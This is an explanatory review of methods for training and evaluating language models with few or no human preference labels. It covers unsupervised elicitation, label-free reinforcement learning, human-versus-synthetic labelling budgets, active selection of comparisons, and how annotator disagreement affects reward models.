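A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck with its first guesses. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately, because later steps corrected them.

### Almost as good as gold labels

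After the search, the pretrained model is either trained on the labels or given them as examples in its prompt. Wen and colleagues tested this with Llama models on four tasks, including TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and Alpaca, which contains pairs of answers to users' requests.

| Task | Human-supplied labels | The model's own labels (ICM) | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
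|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% (gold) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (gold) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% (one person per pair) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% (gold) | 79.7% | 77.0% | Not tested |

The Alpaca result is the most relevant to preference labels. The test counted a choice as correct if it matched the majority of four people, while each training label came from one person. The model's own labels therefore did better than about 2,000 noisy human labels, which is easier than beating gold labels. On the blog posts, five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so the model could do a task that the people who might have labeled its training data mostly could not.

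On TruthfulQA, ICM did about as well as gold labels with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but moderately worse with the 8-billion-parameter one. This fits the elicitation argument, since a larger model should have more knowledge to bring out.

To test whether these tasks just tolerate wrong labels, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's own labels. As examples in a prompt, the randomly corrupted labels always did substantially worse than the model's. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which students recovered more easily from random mistakes than from predictable ones. But an Alpaca prompt held only 160 examples, too few to average out much random error. The model would also probably have made the mistakes in its own labels anyway, so repeating them does little extra damage.

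In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) found the same advantage on four more datasets. They used ICM to predict the values of particular groups, such as a country's majority answer to a survey question. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM examples gave 71.7% accuracy on questions about countries, compared with 71.2% for gold examples. On questions about American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Equally accurate but less coherent labels did about eight points worse on both sets of questions.

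*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) reports that ICM also works on moral judgments. Across four pretrained models, training on ICM labels matched training on human labels for most tasks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 65% to 86% on everyday moral judgments, but only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two outcomes was more pleasant. The 70-billion-parameter version was about 12 points more accurate on average. The benchmark excludes cases on which people disagreed, so the results provide little evidence about contested questions.

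A model seems to need some minimum ability to benefit from ICM, though size alone doesn't guarantee a benefit. Mahbub and colleagues tried ICM with OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, and performance was worse with the resulting examples than with no examples on three of the four datasets.

### An assistant trained on its own labels

To test whether this works for a commercial assistant, Wen and colleagues had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. Such answers are too long for thousands to fit in a prompt, so they modified the search. The model first labelled every pair. The researchers then split the data into parts, fine-tuned a copy of the model on all but one part, and had it relabel the remaining part. They repeated this for every part and settled contradictions in favour of the more confident prediction.

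They trained one reward model on these labels and another on Anthropic's human labels, then used each to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about equally on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. However, all the scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, which may share some preferences with the pretrained Claude model that supplied the labels, and no people compared the assistants.

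Tests of the reward models themselves gave less support to the idea that stronger models need fewer human labels. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences, ICM reward models trained on 5,000 pairs picked the preferred answer 69% of the time with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79% with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Both beat reward models trained on 512 human labels. Compared with reward models trained on 5,000 human labels, the ICM reward model was slightly more accurate with Haiku but less accurate with Sonnet.

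The difference came partly from two hard sets of comparisons, on which most of the reward models were close to chance but Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66%. In this case, the stronger model gained more from its own labels, but it gained even more from human ones. An earlier experiment with weaker models had suggested the opposite. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the project by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a Haiku reward model that beat its human-labelled counterpart on the same benchmark.

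### How much random labels can do

Much simpler procedures than ICM do nearly as well. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave the same pretrained models a few examples with random labels. This recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many gold-labelled ones. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of the result with gold-labelled examples.

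Examples with random labels can show the model that the task is to judge claims and that it should reply "True" or "False", but the labels contain no information about which answers are good. The model must already have the concept it uses to choose between the two replies, so the result strongly supports the elicitation argument. It also makes ICM's scores less remarkable, since most of the improvement on some tasks required only that the model recognise the task.

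Shrivastava and colleagues then added two other parts of ICM. They used the model's predictions from each round as examples for the next, which is called bootstrapping, and removed contradictions between rounds. Together, these steps recovered 83% to 100% of the gap in prompts and 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap with fine-tuning. Wen's team regards mutual predictability as the main reason for ICM's success, and bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly, because the model chooses each new label based on earlier ones. But ICM's compute-intensive search for the most predictable set of labels seems to add little on these tasks.

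Random labels helped less in the survey experiments, where equally accurate but incoherent labels did no better on questions about countries than a prompt with no examples. Mahbub's team used an instruction-trained model for the final predictions, and such a model needs little help to recognise a task. It still needed to learn what people in a particular country tend to think, and incoherent examples teach that poorly.

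The re-examination also found that the original prompts ended in a space, which Llama models usually treat as part of the next word. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model continued with a distance from Spain in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space slightly improved the results without examples and had a larger effect on those with random labels. On the blog posts, the pretrained model scored about 75% with no examples, ten points more than in the original paper, possibly in part because of the prompt. Gold-labelled examples raised the score only to about 78%, which left very little for any method to recover.

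The TruthfulQA result has a more serious flaw, because its consistency rule used gold labels. The rule forced answers to the same question to receive the same label if they shared a gold label. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that does not host its national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If the model classified one of these as wrong, the rule marked the others wrong too. Part of the 90.9% may therefore come from information that a label-free method would not have. The comparison between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models used this dataset, so it has the same flaw.

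When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. They had confirmed the settings with the original team, and other researchers told them of similar trouble. They would have needed gold labels to know when to stop at the peak. ICM did work in the later studies of moral judgments and group values, but it appears to be fragile. It is also slow, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with the larger Llama model took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

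### Where the information comes from

Most of these experiments used about 2,000 training examples. Two of the datasets have more than ten times as many, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with about 30,000. Gold labels improved accuracy by roughly another 10 points. The label-free methods mostly did not improve, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Keeping one fixed set of self-generated labels prevented the collapse but did not improve accuracy. They did not test ICM itself at this size.

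These results suggest that the larger runs teach the model something new instead of only eliciting what it already has. A model's own labels can help it settle on a concept and apply it consistently, but they cannot add anything that pretraining left out. Once the model has settled on a concept, another 28,000 self-generated labels add little, while gold labels can still correct it where its concept differs from the one people want. For Alpaca, the gold labels might have taught it the labellers' tastes. For the maths problems, the model had to judge each solution without working through it, and more gold labels may have taught it to spot errors at a glance. Some of the difference in results may also come from unstable training, as the collapses show.

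Theory points the same way. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, treat a coherent set of answers as one that takes few bits to encode using the pretrained model's predictions. Suppose a developer has N gold labels and considers a candidate set of answers that takes L bits to encode. Their analysis subtracts a penalty from its accuracy on the gold labels:

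penalty = √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 labels and δ at 5%, the penalty is about 10 percentage points for answers that take 100 bits to encode and about 32 for answers that take 1,000. A pretrained model that predicts the right answers well encodes them in fewer bits, which tightens the guarantee. If it predicts the wrong answers well, those get the smaller penalty. Qiu and colleagues write that the supervision is already embedded in the pretrained model. Their theorem covers training with some gold labels, and they offer only a conjecture for training with none.

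Reinforcement learning without labels has the same limit. One popular method has a model attempt a maths problem many times and rewards whichever answer is most common. Suppose the most common answer appears in 40% of attempts. With a reward of 1 and a KL penalty of 0.2, the best policy multiplies the odds of that answer by e⁵, or about 148. Its share rises to 99%, whether or not it is correct.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that a family of label-free training methods sharpens the model's existing preferences. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method. When it fell depended mainly on how often the model's initial confidence was justified, and much less on the algorithm's details. Training on small, specialised datasets avoided the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) derives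 a threshold for dataset size from a mathematical model in which many problems share a parameter.

A model can also learn from outside information without anyone labelling answers. He and colleagues got steadier improvement from tasks in which checking an answer is easier than producing it. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model for images that learns to score captions from the web above altered versions. It cites similar work on text, in which the real continuation of a web page counts as better than one taken from another page. People wrote the pages and captions, but nobody had to judge which version was better. These comparisons teach a model what fits a given image or text, which is only part of what people want from an answer.

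### Poems about the sun

No label-free method can learn a preference that nobody has mentioned. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues built a dataset of poem pairs in which exactly one poem in each pair mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's general concept of a good poem does not favour mentions of the sun.

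The rule is extremely simple, and a few human labels could convey it. Under the idealised assumptions used earlier, 20 error-free labels would identify it among a million rules. A sentence of instructions might work as well. Labels can therefore be essential even when very few are needed.

### Three harder tests

The sun poems are an artificial case, and a model that scores at chance has at least not learned anything harmful. A model could also confidently learn the wrong concept, which is more worrying. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that standard benchmarks hide this danger, because in them no other feature stands out more than truth, about half of the statements are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lacked these properties.

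The researchers tested prompts with no examples, random labels, bootstrapping and several kinds of probe, including CCS. They trained some of the probes with gold labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, hoping the probes would also work on harder tasks. Instead of running ICM, they used bootstrapping, which takes less compute. They did not fine-tune any models.

The first set of tests added or exploited a distracting feature:

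| Data | What the prompt asked for | Distracting feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of maths solutions | The correct solution | A professor's opinion, which favoured one of the two at random | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| Pairs of maths solutions | The correct solution | Extra punctuation in one of the two | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Political statements | Whether the statement was factually correct | Whether it was left-wing or right-wing | All methods except some combinations of probes followed political leaning more closely than fact |
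| Comments on news sites | Whether the comment was sexually explicit | Whether it was toxic | All methods except bootstrapping followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more so |

The political and comment tests are more informative because the distractions were already in the data and the prompts clearly stated what the researchers wanted. Most methods sorted statements by party even when the prompt asked for facts, and all of them did so when it asked for political leaning. The model in these tests had only 8 billion parameters and may not have known whether many of the political claims were true. A stronger model might therefore do better, but it would also represent political leaning more clearly.

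The professor's opinion resembles the weak supervisor's verdict included in the prompt in the earlier experiment. That verdict matched the labels, so training encouraged students to copy it. The professor's opinion was right only half the time, and there were no labels to encourage copying it, but the model's tendency to go along with an authority was enough to lower its accuracy.

In the second test, Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct maths solutions in the training data from none to all. A developer without labels cannot know this share and so cannot correct it. CCS and a similar probe did much worse when every solution was correct than when half were. When every solution was wrong, however, both probes did as well as usual or better, which surprised the researchers. Imbalance therefore does not always harm these probes, but nobody can yet predict when it will.

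The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as views on how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions a high truth score, wrong ones a low score, and the opinions something in between. The researchers measured this by pooling equal shares of the two kinds of statement and calculating

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all scores

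The result is close to 100% if the scores for opinions cluster in the middle, and 50% if the two kinds of statement have identical distributions of scores. Every method without gold labels for the task scored below 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's summary of the work, reports that some methods had only learned to tell maths from politics. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

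Combining several probes, or adding gold labels from the easy task, sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the datasets are unrealistic, particularly the mixture of maths and politics, but their main warning does not depend on how realistic the datasets are. Label-free methods are most useful where nobody can supply gold labels, but without those labels a developer can't directly check whether a method has learned the wrong concept. Because the labels would still be coherent and the model confident, the failure might go unnoticed until it caused harm.

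### The human input that remains

Wen and colleagues write that ICM gives developers only limited control over how the resulting model behaves, so people still have to describe the task or write a constitution. The assistant trained without human labels still depended on someone deciding that answers should be helpful, harmless and honest. In the experiments, people also chose the consistency rules and supplied the gold labels used to check whether the method had worked.

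A few labels can help a lot where pretraining has left gaps. ICM did not significantly improve predictions of survey answers from Nigeria. Mahbub and colleagues then supplied correct answers to four questions the model was least certain about and ran the search again. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points, to 70%. Supplying answers to four randomly chosen questions instead raised it to only 42%.

For alignment, Wen and colleagues propose using ICM to produce the labels in Constitutional AI. People would still have to write the principles and check whether the model interpreted them as intended, possibly with help from other models that point out flaws.

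## How should a fixed labelling budget be spent?

The Nigerian survey experiment showed that a few well-chosen labels can help much more than the same number of random ones. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to decide how much to pay per label, which comparisons to label, and when to use human labels instead of a model's. In experiments, cheap labels have usually worked best for small budgets and careful ones for large budgets. One method that chooses comparisons carefully and updates the model continuously needed a tenth as many labels as ordinary RLHF, though the experiment used a model in place of human judges.

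### More labels or better ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label from a small model at $0.10. These prices are fictitious, since the researchers had in mind tasks where a good label costs far more. The small model had 0.5 billion parameters and had been trained on 8,000 correct labels. The researchers used the labels to fine-tune a pretrained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on questions with two possible answers.

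The student trained on weak labels first and correct ones afterwards. Weak labels improve the model at first, but once it has learned most of what it can from them, another dollar helps more if spent on correct labels. The best split therefore depended on the budget. Buying only weak labels worked best with up to about $64, a mixture worked best from $256 to just under $1,024, and buying only correct labels worked best with larger budgets.

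The boundaries varied somewhat between sets of tasks. These are the best average accuracies that the researchers reached within each budget:

| Budget | Weak labels as a share of all labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

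At $257, weak labels made up 90% of the total but only about half of the spending.

The last column shows the effect of putting two weakly labelled examples before every question during training. This raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at no extra cost. Whether the labels were correct made little difference, which suggests the examples mainly helped the model recognise the task, as random labels did in the label-free experiments.

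Suppose a developer has $256 to spend on labels, correct labels cost $1 each, and weak labels are right 75% of the time. If the mistakes were random, four weak labels would be as useful as one correct label. At $0.10 each, the budget buys 2,560 weak labels, equivalent to 640 correct ones, compared with 256 correct labels bought directly. At $0.50 each, it buys 512 weak labels, equivalent to 128 correct ones. Weak labels are therefore the better purchase only if they cost less than $0.25 each.

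This calculation probably exaggerates the effect of price. Mallen and Belrose tried weak labels at $0.01, $0.10 and $0.50, and their broad conclusions changed little. A small model also makes systematic mistakes, so at some point adding more of its labels stops helping, however cheap they are.

When judges' mistakes are random, a developer learns more by paying for single judgments on different pairs than by asking several people about the same pair. If each judge is right 75% of the time, the majority of three is right 84% of the time, and that majority verdict is worth about 0.47 of a correct label. Three single judgments on three different pairs are worth 0.75. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found the same in simulations with emotion labels, where covering more items beat collecting repeat labels on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested. Repeat labels are still useful for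 measuring how much judges disagree.

Correct labels seem to be better value when the pretrained model is stronger. On a broad test of knowledge, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter Llama model knew, but 256 brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten examples, although it had already had instruction training. If a model needs only a few hundred labels, a modest budget can pay for good ones. Mallen and Belrose call this evidence weak, and they did not test preferences between answers.

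### The same trade-off with preference labels

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI preference data at equal cost in *Human or Synthetic?*. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30. For synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote both answers and a larger model labelled them, which cost about $0.01 per pair for helpful chat and $0.02 for summaries. So $100 bought either 76 human pairs or nearly 10,000 synthetic chat pairs. Nearly all the synthetic cost came from judging, because the larger model compared each pair 32 times.

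The researchers trained three pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first by having them imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which more data made little difference or did harm. One model's win rate on helpful chat fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the synthetic data budget rose to $1,000. Human data from HelpSteer3 had hardly any effect up to $1,000. At $13,000, which paid for 10,000 pairs, it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data did not match synthetic data at any budget tested.

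Training on a small amount of human-labelled data could make a model worse. A Qwen model won 41% of comparisons on summaries before training on human-labelled pairs, and 20% after training on 230 of them. It needed about 6,000 pairs to get back to 41%.

However, these experiments compared whole datasets, not just labels, so some of the advantage of synthetic data may come from better answers. The synthetic pairs contained answers from a model already trained to follow instructions, and the student models imitated those answers. The human-labelled summaries came from a 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues, which used much older models. A language model also judged the results, although it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

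Mixing human and synthetic data did not help, which seems to contradict the mixed regime. On a $13,000 budget for summaries, every mixture gave the Llama model a win rate of 52% to 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic data. But Banerjee and colleagues combined the sources in a single training run, whereas Mallen and Belrose trained on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones. Nobody has yet tested whether that order would make mixing help for preferences.

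Human labels also differ greatly in quality. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit scores made all three models worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 290,000 carefully selected pairs, 1.8% of an earlier collection, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best previous open one, which had 70 billion parameters. Human labels for that project cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, below the $1.30 estimate. At $0.10, human labels would cost about ten times as much as synthetic chat pairs, compared with 130 times at $1.30.

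### Asking about the right comparisons

A label is worth little if the reward model could already have predicted it. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, therefore select the comparison that their reward model is least able to predict consistently. For each prompt, their method works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers, which gives 120 possible pairs.
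2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, called heads, scores each answer. The heads share one large network but start with different random settings, so they tend to disagree where earlier labels have not settled the question.
3. For each pair, a program calculates the probability that each head gives to one answer winning. It selects the pair for which these probabilities vary most.
4. The judge chooses between the two answers.
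5. After every 64 choices, training updates the reward model, its heads and the policy. The updated policy then writes the next answers.

Suppose half the heads put answer A ahead by 3 points and the other half put it ahead by 5. The predicted chances that the judge prefers A are then 95% and 99%, so the developer would learn very little from the judge's choice. If half put A ahead by 1 point and half put B ahead by 1 point, the chances are 73% and 27%, and the choice is much more informative. If every head gives 50%, the variance across heads is zero, so the method can skip pairs that all the heads rate as evenly matched.

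In one example, the prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

Earlier methods that updated the policy continuously tended to collapse eventually. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every reward signal. With fewer than 20,000 preference labels, their method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 labels comparing answers from the starting model. Choosing pairs well explains only part of this tenfold reduction, because continuous updating with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than ordinary RLHF.

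The paper's best-known figure, a thousandfold reduction in labels, is an extrapolation from curves fitted to its results. The researchers projected that a million labels would do as much as a billion in ordinary RLHF. They had 200,000 training prompts, each labelled once, so the projection extends the ordinary RLHF curve to about 5,000 times the largest number of labels tested.

A reward model made all the choices in the experiment, in place of human labellers. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, and it also scored the final policies. The policy was always a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, so the saving in labels came from the method, not from a stronger pretrained model.

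Generating 16 answers uses computing but no extra human time. For a related method, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) similarly recommends generating more candidate answers for each comparison when human labels are scarce, and generating fewer candidates but collecting more comparisons when a model can label cheaply.

Which pairs to label depends on the goal. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want a reward model to rank every pair correctly, so they focus on pairs whose winner is still in doubt. If response A plausibly leads response B by 1 to 5 points, more labels would narrow that range but not change the ranking, whereas they might change it if the range were −0.5 to 1. This rule saved labels in their experiments, but it can direct many labels to near-ties, where judges are least reliable and a wrong choice by the policy matters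 least.

### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from actively selecting which pairs of answers to label. The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using a version of DPO that collects new labels during training. Random selection gave about the same win rates as active selection, which took about 20 times as long per round. They suggest that pretrained models now need so little steering that almost any pair of their own answers is informative enough.

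If they are right, choosing comparisons carefully will matter less as pretrained models improve. But they tested only one selection rule, which picked prompts with unpredictable answers and then the pairs with the widest gap in implied reward. The policy already strongly favours one answer in such pairs, so this rule does almost the opposite of looking for disagreement. The result is stronger evidence against that rule than against active selection in general.

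Active selection did help one weak model, Gemma-2B, keep its accuracy on standard tests. When Oh and colleagues used randomly chosen pairs to train it to be harmless, its accuracy fell by about 10 to 12 points on average with two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy hardly changed. The difference was much smaller for the stronger models.

Simulated judges may also make active selection look better than it is. A single reward model can choose randomly on close pairs, but its labels always reflect the same preferences, while real judges differ in what they want. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a method for simulated control tasks that worked well with artificial labels from a single source. With real labels from many crowdworkers, none of the active methods tested beat its counterpart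 that chose pairs at random. The predictions of an ensemble's heads may keep differing on a pair because people disagree about it, in which case more labels on that pair would not remove the difference.

Nobody has tested Asghari et al.'s method on policies of several sizes or with real judges. A stronger model might gain less from well-chosen questions, or it might be better at identifying what it has yet to learn.

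### Sending the doubtful labels to people

Developers can also have a model label everything and ask people to check only the labels most likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts with labels from GPT-4o and trains a reward model on them. It then sorts the training pairs by how far the reward model scores the answer GPT-4o preferred above the one it rejected. A label with a large positive gap fits the general pattern and is probably right, while a small or negative gap suggests a mistake.

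The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the next most doubtful ones to people. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that fit best. The method leaves out much of the doubtful middle at first and adds it back in later rounds. The final reward model then relabels the whole dataset.

On Anthropic's chat comparisons, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used DPO to train policies on the relabelled data, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of the starting model:

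| Source of labels | Win rate on chat | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

How human labels are used in training matters as much as which examples get them. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues repeated the human labels and left out doubtful AI labels, and accuracy on the chat data reached 87.7% after five rounds. Without these two steps, it reached only 75.8%, almost the same as with no human labels.

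These results overstate what real judges could achieve. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, but the researchers had first used another reward model to find and reverse 25% of the chat labels and 20% of the summary labels. This made the labels they treated as correct unusually easy for a reward model to predict, which helps explain how accuracy could reach about 90% on data where Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the original judges only 63% of the time.

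The method can also miss errors that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o consistently favours longer answers, the reward model will learn this preference and the biased labels will fit it. Those labels will then have large positive gaps, so people will almost never see them. The researchers propose checking a few of the best-fitting labels, amounting to fewer than 0.1% of all pairs.

### How often to ask the expensive judge

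A developer can detect shared bias by giving every item some chance of human review. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to estimate an average rating, such as how often one model beats another. A cheap rater scores every item, and an expensive rater scores a random share p of them. For each item both have scored, the developer subtracts the cheap score from the expensive one, divides the result by p, and adds it to the cheap score. If people check one item in ten, each correction is multiplied by ten to account for the nine unchecked items. The average is then right in expectation, however biased the cheap rater is.

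When every item has the same chance of review, the best value of p is

p = √[(c / C) × E / (V − E)]

Here c and C are the prices of a cheap and an expensive rating, E is the average squared difference between the two, and V is the variance of the expensive ratings. Suppose two models win equally often, so that V is 0.25, and a human rating costs 100 times as much as an AI one. For yes-or-no ratings, E is the cheap rater's error rate, which gives these figures:

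| Cheap rater's error rate | Items a person should rate | Cost compared with human ratings alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 29% |
| 15% | 12% | 70% |
| 25% | All | 100% |

A stronger model can therefore save a lot of human time, but not if it is wrong a quarter of the time. GPT-4o's initial labels in the RLTHF experiment were 74.7% accurate. They were a useful starting point for training, but would not have been accurate enough to help with an estimate of this kind.

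If some items are harder than others, the best policy is to use the expensive rater more often on items the cheap one is likely to get wrong. In a comparison of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, Angelopoulos and colleagues reached a given precision with about 40% of the usual budget. The expensive rater in that test was another language model. The method also measures only an average, and the researchers did not train anything on the ratings.

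### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

Researchers can also train a classifier on a small set of human labels and use it to label the remaining data. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a simple probe on 500 labelled pairs to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, based on a model's internal activity after each answer. They then used the probe to label 50,000 more pairs and trained the model on those.

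On Anthropic's chat comparisons, a probe trained on 500 human labels produced 50,000 labels for DPO. For four of five models, training on the probe's labels beat training directly on the 500 human labels. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, won 47.0% of comparisons against its directly trained version and lost 28.6%. But training directly on 2,500 human labels worked better than using the probe's 50,000, and for one of the five models 1,000 human labels were enough.

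Assuming the probe's mistakes were random gives a similar figure. The probe agreed with the dataset's labels 57% to 62% of the time, and 50,000 labels with random errors and 60% accuracy would be worth 2,000 of the originals. The probe's mistakes probably follow patterns, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows why a large set of propagated labels can be worth so little.

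The crossover may come later with other training methods, since DPO was the most sensitive to the probe's errors. Another language model judged most of these results. In a small check with human judges, DPO on the probe's labels beat DPO on random labels but lost to DPO on all 50,000 original labels.

Model size had no clear effect on the crossover, which stayed in roughly the same range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Size did affect how well a model could label the pairs when simply asked. On one dataset, the smallest model was right 49.8% of the time and the largest 89.9%, well above the roughly 75% that a probe achieved on the smallest model. On Anthropic's comparisons, no model did meaningfully better than chance when asked, so the probe was still useful there.

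Extra training can also remove the information a probe needs. Galatolo and Beloucif examined preferences from people in many countries, grouped by location and age. Preferred and rejected answers produced noticeably different activity in the pretrained models, but the difference was much smaller or had disappeared in versions already trained to be helpful assistants. A developer who wants to serve a group with unusual preferences may therefore get more from a few hundred labels by starting with the pretrained model.

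## Which judgments still have to come from people?

Using human labels carefully reduces the number a project needs, but people still have to say what they personally want, assess work that only experts understand, decide what a model should aim for, and check whether the training worked. Better pretraining lets a developer learn a person's tastes from fewer questions, but so far it has helped much less with expert judgments of research. A more reliable model can even require more human checking, because its remaining mistakes are rarer.

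### What one person wants

Pretraining can teach a model what kinds of people exist and what each kind tends to like, but not which kind is asking. Suppose readers of news summaries fall into 32 equally common types, and the model has learned all of them from public text. Five error-free answers, each ruling out half of the remaining types, would identify a reader's type. A model that had never learned the types would have to ask about length, tone and detail separately. The Nigerian survey experiment followed this pattern, using four well-chosen answers.

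The saving applies to each person, so the total number of answers needed still grows with the number of people. With a million readers, the service in this example needs five million answers, and it has to ask again when tastes change. Readers provide some of this information without being asked, for instance when they request a shorter summary.

Disagreement between annotators often contains the same kind of information. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the sources of disagreement in human-labelled preference datasets into ten categories within four broader classes. Most disagreements came from factors such as underspecified tasks or the style of the answers. If someone asks for a plan for a weekend in Rome, two careful judges can choose different answers because the person didn't specify how detailed the plan should be. Disagreement is usually treated as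 simple noise, which is therefore wrong for much of the data.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement differently, into the data (such as ambiguous text), the task (such as unclear instructions) and the annotators (their preferences, backgrounds and errors). It also separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. The three sources can interact, for example when people from different groups consistently read the same ambiguous sentence in different ways.

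Developers can tell real disagreement between judges from random mistakes by asking the same judges twice. Suppose 60% of judges choose answer A. If each judge has a fixed preference, they all give the same answer the second time. If they all prefer A but make random mistakes 40% of the time, only 52% repeat their first choice. A dataset with one anonymous label per pair would look the same in both cases. A strong pretrained model could guess which explanation is more plausible, but developers could not confirm its guess from those labels.

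### What an averaged reward model loses

A single reward model gives each answer one score, so it has to turn a split in people's preferences into a small overall preference. If 60% of people prefer a brief answer and 40% a detailed one, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the brief answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the policy starts out writing each kind of answer half the time and training uses a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a brief answer by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. It then writes brief answers 98% of the time, and the 40% of people who prefer detailed answers get them 2% of the time.

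The labels also understate strong preferences. Suppose that 60% of people value A 3 points above B, while the other 40% value B 6 points above A. If scores are comparable between people, B is better by 0.6 points on average. But the majority chooses A 95% of the time and the minority chooses B almost always, so about 57% of the labels favour A. Doubling the strength of the minority's preference would barely change its labels, because nearly all of them already favour B.

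Zhang and colleagues found that neither standard reward models nor language-model judges account for this kind of divergence. This affects tests as well as training, because a test that accepts only one answer to a divisive question rewards whichever style its judges happened to prefer. They developed ways to identify divisive pairs so that developers can give those pairs less weight. This prevents a narrow majority from deciding everything, but it also discards evidence about what the minority wants.

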